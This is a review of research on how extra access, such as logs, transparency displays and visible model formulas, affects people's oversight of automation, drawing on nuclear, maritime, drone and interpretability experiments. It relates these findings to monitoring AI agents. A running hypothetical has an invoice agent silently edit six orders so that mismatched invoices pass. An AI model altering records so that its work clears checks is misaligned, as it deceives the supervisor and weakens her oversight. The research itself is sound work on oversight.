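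An overseer who sees both outputs and a log sees everything that an overseer with outputs alone would see. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the same example in abstract form, stating that seeing both X and Y is more informative than seeing X alone. An overseer can always ignore the log and act as she would have without it, so an ideal overseer never does worse for having it.

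The result does not rank every pair of sources. The log alone might be better than the reasoning text alone for finding altered orders, and worse for predicting tomorrow's errors. When the only question is whether a run is faulty, *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that the comparison depends only on the rates of two kinds of error, missed faults and false alarms. One log viewer is better than another for every overseer only if it catches at least as many faulty runs at each rate of false alarms. If each viewer is better over part of the range, the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

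Blackwell's ideal decision-maker spends no time or effort reading, never gets distracted and draws the right conclusion from everything she reads. If real people make worse decisions with more access, at least one of these assumptions is false for them, but the log may still have been informative.

Reading time is the simplest explanation. At two seconds a line, a log of three thousand lines takes 100 minutes to read, and the supervisor might have used that time to check invoices against the order confirmations in her mailbox. The log may also distract her, so that she skims the summary even though she has time to read everything. Or she may read the right line carefully and misinterpret it. An experimenter can distinguish these three explanations by removing the time limit, highlighting the relevant line, or asking what the line means. If highlighting solves the problem, the firm needs a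 better display, but if people still misread the highlighted line, the firm needs to explain the edits or train the reader.

Kaddour and colleagues found a possible case of misreading, although their reviewers were AI agents. With all three models, agents that estimated the chance of success before a fix existed ranked the tasks slightly better than agents that also saw the finished fix. In one task about a web browser's dark mode, the first agent estimated 45 per cent because it could not check the name of a setting. The reviewing agent saw a plausible fix and estimated 82 per cent, but the fix failed. The differences in ranking were too small to be conclusive with 100 tasks, so this is only weak evidence that seeing the finished fix made the agents worse at judging it.

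A supervisor can also misread good evidence by reacting to it too strongly or too weakly. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows that overreaction can make information worse than none. This happens with the log viewer at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. A supervisor who holds every flagged invoice, because the viewer catches 80 per cent of bad ones, incurs an expected cost of €240, compared with €200 if she had never seen the log and had paid every invoice.

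Underreaction is less dangerous. Whitmeyer notes that people who always move only part of the way from their earlier belief to the correct one can't end up worse off than with no information. But they can still do worse with more detailed information than with less. In his example, a person believes an action has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. It pays 20 if it succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, so it is worth taking only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. The person moves only halfway from their earlier belief to the one the evidence supports.

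A simple report gives the chance as either 0 or 75 per cent. When it gives 75 per cent, the person believes the chance is 62.5 per cent and correctly acts. A more detailed report divides the 75 per cent cases into two equal groups, with chances of 62.5 and 87.5 per cent. The person still acts in the 87.5 per cent cases, but in the others believes the chance is only 56.25 per cent and does nothing, although acting would be better on average. The average payoff falls from 5 to about 4.6. An overseer who is slow to believe warnings might similarly do better with a plain "check this invoice" than with a graded suspicion score.

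Whitmeyer studies rules that distort correct beliefs in a consistent way, with Bayes' rule as the case of no distortion, and proves that only Bayes' rule ensures both that more information never hurts and that it sometimes helps. People who don't follow Bayes' rule may therefore make some decisions better with a less detailed log. The theorem doesn't establish how common those decisions are, so it is no reason to withhold logs in general.

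### Measuring what people leave unused

If an overseer with a log does no better than one without, either the log contained little useful information or she didn't use it. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to distinguish these cases. They treat the person's decisions as a source of information, reasoning that any information a person uses must eventually affect what she decides.

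Let D be her decisions and L the log, and let R be the average payoff that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with a given source. The information in the log that she left unused is worth

R(D and L) − R(D)

If this difference is near zero, either the log has no value for the decision or her decisions already reflect its contents. If the difference is large, an ideal decision-maker who knew her decisions could still improve on them by reading the log.

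Suppose that, with 400 invoices and a 1 per cent failure rate, the supervisor notices a random half of the flags and holds those invoices. She catches 40 per cent of the bad invoices and holds 5 per cent of the good ones, at an expected cost of €1,299. Using every flag would lower the expected cost by another €701, to €598. Compared with having no log, she saves €681 of a possible €1,382.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people tried to identify deepfake videos. They estimated the value of all the available information, which consisted of the AI's predictions, people's own judgements and seven features of the videos, such as a flickering face. The AI's predictions alone provided about 65 per cent of this value, and people's unaided decisions about 15 per cent. When people had seen the AI's predictions, their decisions provided about 30 per cent,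 less than half of what relying on the AI alone would have provided.

They also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. Two AI models were about equally accurate, but one used two features that the experimenters had disguised so that people could not interpret them. Its predictions could therefore add more to people's own judgements. They reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other model, which is a small difference given how much more they could add.

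Showing people how each feature affected the prediction did not help. When the experimenters also highlighted the features through which the better model added information that people lacked, the reduction was 6.9 points, compared with 6.0 with no explanation. This suggests that pointing people to what they are missing works better than explaining everything. But Guo and colleagues designed the task so that people would lack this information, and they say the method still needs testing in real work.

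A record of how well people actually decide is still needed alongside the measure. A supervisor who paid every flagged invoice and held all the others would do terribly, but the formula would find no unused information in the flags, because her decisions would be their exact reverse. The measure also doesn't show how much of the information a person could realistically use. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which presents an earlier version of the method, lists its reliance on an ideal decision-maker as a limitation. Someone who has to read the log before noon might not be able to gain the full €701.

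The method also needs many cases with known outcomes. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, a thousand invoices contain about ten bad ones, too few to estimate reliably how much information the supervisor missed.

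## Nuclear operators and ship navigators shown what the automation is doing

Human-factors researchers have tested what extra access does for people who oversee automation for a living, including nuclear operators and ships' navigators. They call what they vary agent transparency, meaning how much of an automated agent's state, reasons and predictions its interface shows. A transparent display in these experiments usually works like a live action log, often with some reasons and forecasts added. (Confusingly, engineers in fields such as teleoperation call automation "transparent" when the user doesn't notice it at all.)

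### Crews in a nuclear simulator

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in which licensed operating crews ran a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. The first two dealt with automation built into individual components. For example, a controller might hold the water in a tank at a set level, and an interlock might keep a pump from starting until a valve is open. An operator who doesn't know about the interlock would see that the pump won't start, but not why.

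The transparent displays showed this automatic activity next to the relevant component, and dedicated screens let operators follow controllers and automatic programs in more detail. The second experiment also compared three verbal feedback conditions: no feedback, a report of what equipment had failed, and a report of what had failed and why.

In the third experiment, software carried out a cold start-up of the plant by itself, while the crew watched and stepped in if something interrupted it. With transparency, the crew had two extra displays showing which part of the sequence the software was executing, what it had already done, what actions were still to come, and any alerts. Without these displays, the crew had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings.

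van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, give the direction of each effect of transparency but not its size:

| | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Procedure automation (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | No change in experiment 1; higher self-ratings in experiment 2 when feedback gave the cause | No change |
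| Perceived workload | Lower | No change |
| Response to plant upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Process deviations detected | More | Fewer |
| Verifications of system information | More | Fewer |
| Goals achieved, such as completing a start-up | More | No change |

In the first two experiments, nearly every measure of performance improved. The crews detected more deviations, responded faster and achieved more of their goals. The faster responses and achieved goals make it unlikely that detections rose only because the crews had become readier to report a deviation.

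The evidence on awareness is much weaker. Both experiments used SART, the self-rating questionnaire that tends to track confidence. The gain in the second experiment therefore shows that operators felt better informed when they heard why equipment had failed, and they may well have been. In the first experiment, crews performed better without rating their awareness any higher. They may have understood more without noticing, or an indicator beside a pump may have saved them time looking for the cause without giving them a better picture of the whole plant. Stopping the simulator and asking the crews questions could have distinguished between these explanations.

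The third experiment replaced SART with the Process Overview Measure. As its name suggests, this measure concerns the process, meaning the plant, so an operator could have learned a good deal about the software without scoring any better. The lack of improvement therefore doesn't show that the crews learned nothing from the two extra displays. But the crews detected fewer deviations in the plant when they had the displays, and detecting deviations is a large part of an operator's job.

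### Why the third experiment came out differently

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency appears to bring the expected benefits for component automation, but they advise caution in extending it to agents. A plausible reason for the difference is that agents take more work to follow. A crew needs to know about an interlock only when it acts or fails, but software that runs a start-up acts continually, so following it is a separate task on top of watching the plant.

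The review by van de Merwe and colleagues suggests two ways this could have hurt the crews. They may have lacked the capacity to monitor the plant and the agent at once, or the separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

The workload ratings count against the first suggestion, since crews with too much to do should have rated the work as harder, and they did not. This isn't decisive, because people can keep a job manageable by quietly dropping part of it, but the results still fit distraction better than overload. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) therefore goes further than the results allow when it cites a 2009 experiment, evidently the third one here, as having demonstrated that transparency may overload operators and distract them from core tasks.

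They are also consistent with complacency, which means checking automation less than its error rate and the stakes call for. Crews who could watch the software working through its steps may have felt less need to check the plant. Eye tracking would help to distinguish complacency from distraction. Distracted operators would look at the agent's displays instead of the plant's readings, whereas complacent operators might look less at both.

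The three experiments can't show whether the kind of automation or the placement of the information made the difference, because both changed together. The first two put much of the information beside the component it described, while the third put it on separate screens. A better test would have the same software run the start-up for every crew. Some crews would see its actions marked on the plant displays they already use, some would see the same information on separate screens, and some would not see it at all. If only the crews with separate screens missed more deviations, the problem would be the screens. If both informed groups did worse than the crews without the information, Skraaning and Jamieson's reading would look much stronger.

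Goal achievement was also a poorer test of the display in the third experiment. The software was carrying out the start-up, so the crew, and therefore the display, probably had less effect on whether the plant reached its target.

The experiments give some reason to mark the six edited orders in the morning summary, which the accounts supervisor already reads, rather than list every step of the night's work in a second window. The marked summary would be closer to the displays in the first two experiments, while the second window would resemble those in the third. However, none of the experiments compared the two arrangements for the same automation.

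Hiding what automation is doing can also be dangerous. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb, and on both flights the sensor was faulty. The pilots had no way to tell from the cockpit that the software was active, and the operations manual did not mention it, so they fought a system they could not understand. Boeing had assumed that the software was fail-safe and would never need a human to intervene.

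The same report cites electronic stability control in cars as a system that works well without the driver seeing it work. It corrects a loss of traction silently, and drivers would gain little from a display of what it is doing. Hiding automation is reasonable when the person in charge will never have to step in, but if the designer is wrong about that, the person will have no information when they do have to step in.

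### Navigators reading a ship's plans

Ships' navigators did learn more from seeing an agent's reasoning. In a 2024 experiment, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and groundings. The experiment used sixteen traffic situations at two levels of complexity, and four versions of the display that showed different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

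The experiment is relevant to future ships that would sail with nobody at the helm. Van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes operators who would monitor such a ship remotely and take over when necessary. A navigator on a conventional ship judges the risk of collision personally, but a remote supervisor has to decide whether the system has assessed that risk correctly, and so needs to know something about how it reached its decision. The 2022 review suggests that a display might include boxes around the vessels the system has detected, how it has classified them, which ones it has identified as collision risks, and which of the possible courses it ranks highest.

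According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they need to avoid collisions. They then developed the interface in workshops with five navigators.

More transparency improved awareness without increasing workload. But the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. SPAM relies on response time, so it might not have detected the gain in awareness. The delay is still a drawback, and the researchers advise caution with such displays when time is short. Whether the delay matters at sea depends on how long the navigator has before the ships get close.

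Complex traffic raised navigators' workload, slowed their comprehension and lowered their awareness at every level of transparency. The exception was how well they comprehended the situation, the second of Endsley's levels of awareness. Transparency cancelled the effect of complexity on that level, and navigators understood the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic.

Transparency improved comprehension more in complex traffic than in simple traffic. As an invented example, suppose navigators who see only the planned manoeuvre answer 70 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly in simple traffic and 50 per cent in complex traffic. If also seeing the reasoning raises both scores to 80 per cent, the gain is 10 points in simple traffic and 30 in complex traffic.

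This pattern gives limited support to the idea that extra access helps most when the outcome is uncertain. Complex traffic probably makes it harder to tell whether a manoeuvre is safe, but the experiment didn't vary how often the system was wrong, and that kind of uncertainty may have different effects. The more transparent displays may also have shown navigators some of the answers to questions about the system's reasoning, which would help most in complex traffic, where the reasoning is harder to guess. None of the reported measures shows whether the navigators would have caught the system making a dangerous turn.

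The navigators also had an easier assignment than the nuclear crews. Their task was to interpret the system, so paying attention to its display directly helped them do it, while the crews had to follow the software and watch a plant. An experiment in which navigators supervised several ships, or kept their own lookout while reading the system's reasoning, would show whether their gains persist when other tasks compete for their attention.

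### How typical these results are

Few experiments on transparency have measured awareness at all. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues began with 1,714 search results and ended with 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, the oldest from 2014. Nine of them measured awareness, and five of those found some gain:

- Two found an overall improvement.
- One found better comprehension and projection but did not report an overall score.
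- Two had mixed results, one of them being the set of three nuclear experiments, which the review counts as a single study.

The other four found no effect. Both of the overall improvements come from the same research team, which had people supervise drones.

"Measured awareness" also overstates what some studies did, because they used only self-ratings. The second study with mixed results, on missions that combined helicopters and drones, used both SART and SAGAT. Participants answered more of the SAGAT questions correctly when they could see the agent's reasoning, predictions and uncertainties, but SART showed no difference, so the study would have counted as another failure if the researchers had used SART alone.

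*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), an earlier review for Australia's defence ministry, found even less evidence. Only one of the five studies it found measured awareness. In that study, people's awareness improved when they saw the agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when the display also included the agent's uncertainty. The two reviews probably cover some of the same experiments, so their counts shouldn't be added.

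Bhaskara also found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some studies adding more information made it worse. She suggests that too much information may overwhelm operators. But as in the nuclear simulator, people did not report a higher workload, so the evidence for overload is indirect.

The designs differ so much that it is hard to tell which information helps. One robot's messages to its operator described what it had detected and how it was responding, such as turning left because there was an obstacle on the right. A more transparent version added that it was turning to avoid a collision. This addition did not improve operators' awareness, which is not very surprising, since most people could guess why a robot steers around an obstacle. But it increased the workload they reported, apparently because there was more to read. The result applies to that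 added explanation and is weak evidence about whether operators benefit from knowing an agent's predictions.

Eight of the 17 studies based their displays on one model, which sorts information about an agent into levels that correspond to Endsley's three. According to Skraaning and colleagues, designers have interpreted the model inconsistently, sometimes assigning information to the wrong level, even within a single interface. They describe the model's effects on awareness as sparse and weak. For one study, they print figures of 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 means that transparency explains all the variation. Those effects would be enormous, so the figures are probably a misprint for 0.06 to 0.07.

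Another problem is that all 17 studies compared displays that added more and more information, so people who saw an agent's predictions usually saw its reasoning as well. If they did better, the predictions or the combination might have helped, and if they did worse, the predictions might have misled them or the screen might have shown too much. Separating these effects would require showing some people the predictions without the reasoning.

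The participants are another reason for caution. Twelve of the 17 studies used people without relevant expertise, often students, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. A student who has just learned to supervise a simulated drone may need explanations a professional would find obvious, or may not see why a piece of information matters when a professional would use it at once.

The evidence on decisions is somewhat better than the evidence on awareness. In six studies, people judged proposals from an agent, such as a plan for sending drones to defend a base. Three of these studies found that transparency improved their judgments, and one found no effect. In at least one study, people accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones, so they had become better at telling good plans from bad, not just more willing to object. Transparency slowed responses in one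 study, sped them up in two and made no difference in another.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarizes a later and even more favourable meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency produced a large improvement in the accuracy of people and automation working together and a medium improvement in speed. Transparency also increased people's awareness and their dependence on the automation.

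Some of the gain in accuracy may come from that dependence. If an agent is right 95 per cent of the time, a person who stops overruling its good decisions will improve the joint score without catching any more errors. Reduced checking has appeared among professionals too. In one of the 17 studies, airline pilots reviewing an automated planner's choice of where to divert aircraft verified its plans less when the planner was more transparent. They may have saved time because the display already showed them what they needed, or they may merely have come to trust the planner, which would make them more likely to miss a bad diversion.

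## Monitoring automation that seldom fails

Checking automation matters most on the rare occasions when it fails, but every good result gives an overseer another reason not to check. Psychologists have studied this problem since at least the early 1990s, and some of their experiments varied how often the automation failed.

### Steady and changing reliability

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults did three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while software monitored four gauges. When a gauge drifted out of range, the software usually turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press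 a key.

Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The software caught 14 of them in every block for some participants and 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Everyone had the same gauges and lights, and the experimenters told them that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

In the first ten minutes, the groups caught similar shares of the faults the software missed. After that, people whose software varied did significantly better in every block. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate for people with steady software stayed low. The experimenters then switched off the software's fault detection for the last 20 minutes. People with steady software improved but still didn't catch up with the others.

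*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a further experiment in which watching the gauges was the only task. People then detected faults very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. So they could see the faults, and missing them depended on having other work to do. When people also had to steer and manage fuel, those whose software had constant reliability did no better at these tasks than those whose software varied in reliability, so neglecting the gauges gave them no measurable benefit.

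Parasuraman and colleagues explain the difference with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms a view of a device when they first encounter it, and stops questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. A settled view is harder to form when the software's performance noticeably improves or worsens every ten minutes.

Among people whose software failed at a steady rate, those who had to catch seven faults in each block missed about as large a share as those who had to catch two, and the difference was not significant. If rare failures were the whole cause of complacency, the seven-fault group should have been more alert. But each group probably had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

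The experiment also measured how many faults people caught, not how often they looked at the gauges. A person who divides attention sensibly among three tasks will miss some faults without being complacent. The best evidence of complacency comes from the people with the less reliable steady software. That software missed nearly half of all the faults, so it is hard to see checking so little as a sensible decision.

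Even the more reliable software failed about once every five minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could also limit performance when automation is 99 to 100 per cent reliable, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The accounts supervisor has other work to do and has seen eleven months of clean summaries, so she is more like the people with steady software than those whose software varied in reliability. Her firm could add known bad invoices to some mornings' batches and see whether she finds them. The experiment gives some reason to vary the number, since people responded more to changes in reliability than to its level.

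### Losing track of a task

An overseer who notices a failure still has to work out what is going on. Human-factors researchers call the difficulty of taking over a task from automation the "out-of-the-loop problem". SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, divides the problem into detecting that the system has failed and understanding what state it is in.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. When the expert system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and this delay went along with low situation awareness. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while working with the system. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people watched the system solve the problem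 instead of working it out themselves.

That explanation implies that comprehension should suffer more than perception, because a passive viewer still sees the facts on the screen but does less with them. It also suggests that logs can help only so much, because they give a passive overseer more to watch without making her work anything out. Asking the supervisor to predict which invoices the agent should query, before she sees which ones it did query, might improve her understanding more than a longer log would.

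The out-of-the-loop problem does not appear every time a person takes a task back. In another experiment in the 1992 report, software took over one of the three flight tasks for ten minutes and then returned it. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance. However, when asked afterwards about small irregularities in the software's work, people reported noticing only half of those in steering, 40 per cent of those in gauge monitoring and a quarter of those in fuel management. These figures depend partly on memory. The handover was also easier than the one in Endsley and Kiris's study, because it was scheduled and did not follow a failure.

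### Whether more automation costs awareness

If control protects awareness, automating less should help preserve it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation, between manual control and full automation, as a way to keep people involved. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that as automation took over more of a task, people tended to perform better while it worked, but they had less situation awareness, and performed worse when it failed.

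In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that this applies to complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They list the results of those four alongside those of their own experiment, in which licensed operators ran a full-scope nuclear simulator with four levels of automated procedures.

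| Participants | Routine performance as automation increased | Performance after return to manual control | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel without relevant expertise | Worse | Not listed | No clear change |
| Active-duty military personnel in a futuristic task | No clear change | Not listed | No clear change |
| Air traffic controllers | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
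| Airline pilots | Better | Not listed | Not listed |
| Nuclear operators | No clear change | Not listed | Better |

None of the studies found that awareness fell, and the nuclear operators' awareness rose substantially. Automated procedures may have freed them to look at the plant as a whole, though the listed results can't show whether this was the reason.

The table is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it looks. Most of the entries are "no clear change", and Jamieson and Skraaning used the meta-analysis's method of ranking results by whether differences were statistically significant. A small study can therefore produce "no clear change" even if automation has a real drawback. They have doubts about this method themselves. More importantly, the trade-off is mainly about what happens when automation fails, and only the study of air traffic controllers has a result for that. The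 table gives good reason not to apply findings from students to control rooms, but little reason to think that professionals recover well from failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, an engineer who has long worked on levels of automation. Kaber accepts that individual experiments have given inconsistent results. He wants researchers to develop more detailed models, and argues that designers should keep using levels of automation in the meantime because it is a handy concept and nothing has replaced it. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that more detail won't help if the concept is wrong, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a model that predicts badly.

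Their best examples are several airlines that first defined levels of automation as a strict hierarchy, then gave this up because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations. The same objection applies to AI agents. If one invoice agent may edit orders but not pay suppliers, and another may do the reverse, neither is more automated in any simple sense. The firm would learn little from their automation levels about which one its supervisor needs to watch more closely.

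### Transparency at two failure rates

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has run the experiments that come closest to testing whether access helps more when automation fails more often. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people, mostly students, each completed 120 missions. On each mission they chose between two uncrewed vehicles that differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Hazards such as thunderstorms changed these figures. An automated aid recommended one vehicle, and people had to accept or reject its recommendation.

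Everyone saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle. Half also saw which hazards it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each one. The aid made mistakes by leaving out a hazard or miscalculating its effect, so a careful reader could find the faulty step in this display, as in a log. The aid's information was accurate on 90 per cent of missions for half the people in each group, and on 65 per cent for the other half. People did not know the exact rates, but the experimenters described the first aid as highly reliable and the second as only reasonably reliable.

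When the recommendation was right, a person succeeded only by accepting it and correctly judging whether the information behind it was accurate. This test is stricter than most because nobody could pass it consistently just by agreeing. With the less detailed display, people scored worse when the aid was less reliable, but reliability made no significant difference with the more detailed display. The extra information therefore helped more when the aid failed more often, as one would expect from the argument from information theory.

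A ceiling effect may explain part of this pattern. People with the 90 per cent aid averaged 93 per cent on this measure across both displays, so the detailed display could not have added much. Differences in the missions are a less likely explanation, because the effects were the same or stronger when Gegoff and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the 90 missions that were identical for both aids.

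The results are much less encouraging for catching bad recommendations. With the 90 per cent aid, people rejected 65 per cent of wrong recommendations with the detailed display and 67 per cent without it. With the 65 per cent aid, people with the detailed display rejected 76 per cent. This may mean that the display helped people catch errors only when errors were common, but the test for such a difference was inconclusive. The 90 per cent aid gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions, and on some of those its recommendation was still right, so each person's rejection rate is based on very few cases.

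Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with the highly reliable aid looked less closely at the extra information. The researchers did not track where people looked, so they can't rule out that people read the information but misunderstood it. People made correct decisions fastest with both the reliable aid and the detailed display, which is consistent with less checking. The detailed display also lowered workload overall and cut the average time for a correct decision from 18 seconds to 13.5, but it did not raise people's confidence in their correct decisions.

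Two earlier experiments by other researchers also varied both reliability and transparency. In one, transparency improved people's use of an aid by about the same amount whether the aid was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. In the other, trust rose with reliability, but nothing else changed. The evidence that transparency helps more when automation fails more often therefore comes mainly from one experiment, and that evidence concerns people's acceptance of good advice.

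### Better discrimination without more errors caught

Later work by Loft's group found the same imbalance. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six of the group's experiments on uncrewed vehicles. On average, higher transparency made people faster, lowered their workload and increased their trust. It also increased their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. They accepted more of the right recommendations but did not reject more of the wrong ones, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid in general.

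A person's sensitivity, measured by d′, can rise without her catching any more errors. Suppose she accepts 88 per cent of good recommendations and rejects 67 per cent of bad ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. If a better display leads her to accept 94 per cent of good recommendations while she still rejects 67 per cent of bad ones, her d′ rises to about 2.0. With that same d′, she could in principle keep accepting 88 per cent of good recommendations and reject about 79 per cent of bad ones instead. An employer who cares most about missed failures would prefer that, and might have to ask for it explicitly.

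*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested an aid that was right on 75 per cent of missions. For about half of the 131 participants, the aid also stated whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they were told meant 90 and 60 per cent. When the aid was less confident, people rejected more bad recommendations but also more good ones, and took longer to decide. Their ability to tell good recommendations from bad did not change significantly, so the label mostly changed how readily they objected.

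Transparency improved sensitivity overall, with no clear difference between missions where the aid was 60 per cent confident and those where it was 90 per cent confident. This counts against the simple version of the hypothesis that access helps most when the outcome is uncertain, though the two confidence levels may be too close together to reveal a modest effect.

### Higher stakes and the choice to look

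The stakes can change how much people check automation even if its failure rate stays the same. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), people checked an automated aid's advice more on high-risk missions than on low-risk ones. They also rejected more of its wrong recommendations and reported a higher workload. Making the aid more transparent reduced checking and removed the extra time people took on high-risk decisions, but it did not make their decisions more accurate.

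Tatasciore and colleagues raised the stakes in the same way, by taking more from a person's bonus for a mistake on a high-risk mission. This had no effect on accuracy. A somewhat larger loss from a student's bonus is a mild penalty, so we can learn little from either result about people who could be responsible for a collision or a fraudulent payment.

People could also choose whether to see the detailed display. It appeared at once after one click, but people asked for it on only 41 per cent of missions, and about one person in five never asked. They were more likely to ask when a mission seemed difficult, but not when the stakes were high. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate than having either display all the time.

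People looked for more information when they felt unsure, which is a poor way to find silent defects because such defects give them no reason to feel unsure. The six edited invoices seemed to be among the easiest matches in the batch, so a supervisor who opened the log only for difficult cases would not have checked them. Tatasciore and colleagues also report that in the group's earlier experiments, transparency did not offset the harm done by time pressure or by having another task to do.

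Even the more reliable aid in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues gave inaccurate information on 10 per cent of missions, so their results may not apply to automation that fails much less often. Such automation is hard to study. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, a person would have to complete about 2,000 missions to encounter 20 failures, which would take roughly nine hours at the pace of Gegoff's participants, excluding training and breaks. An experimenter could instead recruit many more people and show each a single failure after a long run of correct advice. This would also better match the situation of the accounts supervisor, who has seen no failures before the one she needs to catch.

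## People shown a model's workings or its written reasoning

The displays in the uncrewed-vehicle experiments showed people how an aid had scored two options. Machine-learning researchers have also shown people the formula inside a model, an explanation of a single prediction, or the text a language model writes before it answers. People often like having this information, but well before chatbots became common, experiments were producing discouraging results about whether it helps them judge the model better.

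### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) describes four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. One version used only two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway.

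Some people saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predicted price. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded prices for all but one apartment. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 in each of the four groups that had a model and 252 in a group without one. People practised on ten apartments, learning the actual price of each, then saw twelve more. Each time, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers made up one of these, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it didn't account for how few bedrooms there were relative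 to bathrooms.

People who could see the two-feature formula were much better at predicting the model's output. The reported test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other groups with a model. A randomly chosen person from that group would have predicted the output better than a randomly chosen person from the others about 73 per cent of the time.

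They did not follow the model's advice any more closely on ordinary apartments than people who had the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. They would have done better if they had, because people's own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's. They said they were more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not clearly recur in the second experiment.

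Most surprisingly, for the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the coefficients, whether two or eight, corrected the price less than people who could not. The table shows how this result held up, with effect sizes again calculated from the test statistics.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
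| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse by about 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before meeting the model | No clear effect |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction | Worse by about 0.4 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No clear effect |

The effects are fairly small. Even in the fourth experiment, a randomly chosen person who didn't see the coefficients would have corrected the price more than a randomly chosen person who did only about 60 per cent of the time. But the effect is the opposite of what most people would expect, and it appeared in three separate groups of participants.

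### Why predicting a model doesn't mean catching its mistakes

Someone who knows that each bathroom adds $350,000 can work out the model's price for any apartment. To correct that price, she also has to notice that the apartment is unusual and judge for herself what it is worth, and the formula doesn't help with either. Similarly, an accounts supervisor who knows that the agent clears any invoice that matches its order could predict that it would clear the €4,820 invoice without noticing that the agent had changed the order first.

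This explains why the formula might fail to help, but not why it did harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift toward a number the person has just seen. In the first two experiments, people priced each apartment with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. People who could see the formula had often correctly guessed the model's prediction, which was too high. The others tended to assume, wrongly, that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower, and seeing this lower number probably made their own price estimates more accurate.

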